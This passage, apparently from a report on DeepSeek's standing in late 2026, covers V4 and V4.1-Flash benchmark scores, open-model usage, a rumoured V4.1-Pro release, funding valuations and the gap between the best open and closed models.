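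It is harder to say how many people used V4. Anyone can download the weights and run them without DeepSeek's knowledge, and rankings of app downloads miss the developers who were its main audience. The best evidence is about open models in general. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. They credit open models' success that summer to GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they say can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

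By August, DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash-0731, had overtaken the April version of V4-Pro. On a revised Intelligence Index, *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives the April V4-Pro 44 points, V4-Flash-0731 50 and Kimi K3 57. V4-Pro's score fell from 52 because the tests changed, so the April and August scores aren't comparable. Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) described the official V4-Pro, released on 13 August, as an attempt to regain ground from Chinese rivals. The official version scored 53, placing third among open models.

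### DeepSeek's position in December 2026

DeepSeek's main model is now V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek released it on 10 September and announced that it would phase out V4-Pro, because several outside testers had found the new model better, faster and cheaper (DeepSeek, 2026). V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion for both.

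On DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched the best closed models at some kinds of work. Yicai reports that it scored highest in DeepSeek's comparison on DeepSWE and on tests of cybersecurity and automation. It was behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on graduate-level science questions. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, Franzen (2026) concluded from outside testers' early results that the model's strength was its performance for the price, not a clear lead in intelligence.

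The rumoured release of a larger V4.1-Pro is overdue. On 8 November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was already testing it on some users. The evidence was a developer's test of "V4 Pro" on 50 private tasks, in which it solved 32, compared with 24 for the August version. But DeepSeek had said that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, so the developer may have tested V4.1-Flash instead. 快科技 also passed on a rumour of a release within a week. At the start of December, 鉅亨網's list still included no launch, and its latest item was about DeepSeek hiring people to work on robotics.

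Investors nevertheless value DeepSeek much more highly than in the spring. In April, Gordon cited reports of a funding round that would value the company at $20 billion. By September, according to Yicai, DeepSeek was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of 500 billion yuan, or about $70 billion, and considering a listing in Shanghai. DeepSeek had not commented on either plan.

The best open model is now Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the scale Raschka uses, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the closed models, about half of R1's gap. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no open model had done better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.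 To lead the open models again, DeepSeek would need V4.1-Pro to score above 337 before a rival raises the top open score.
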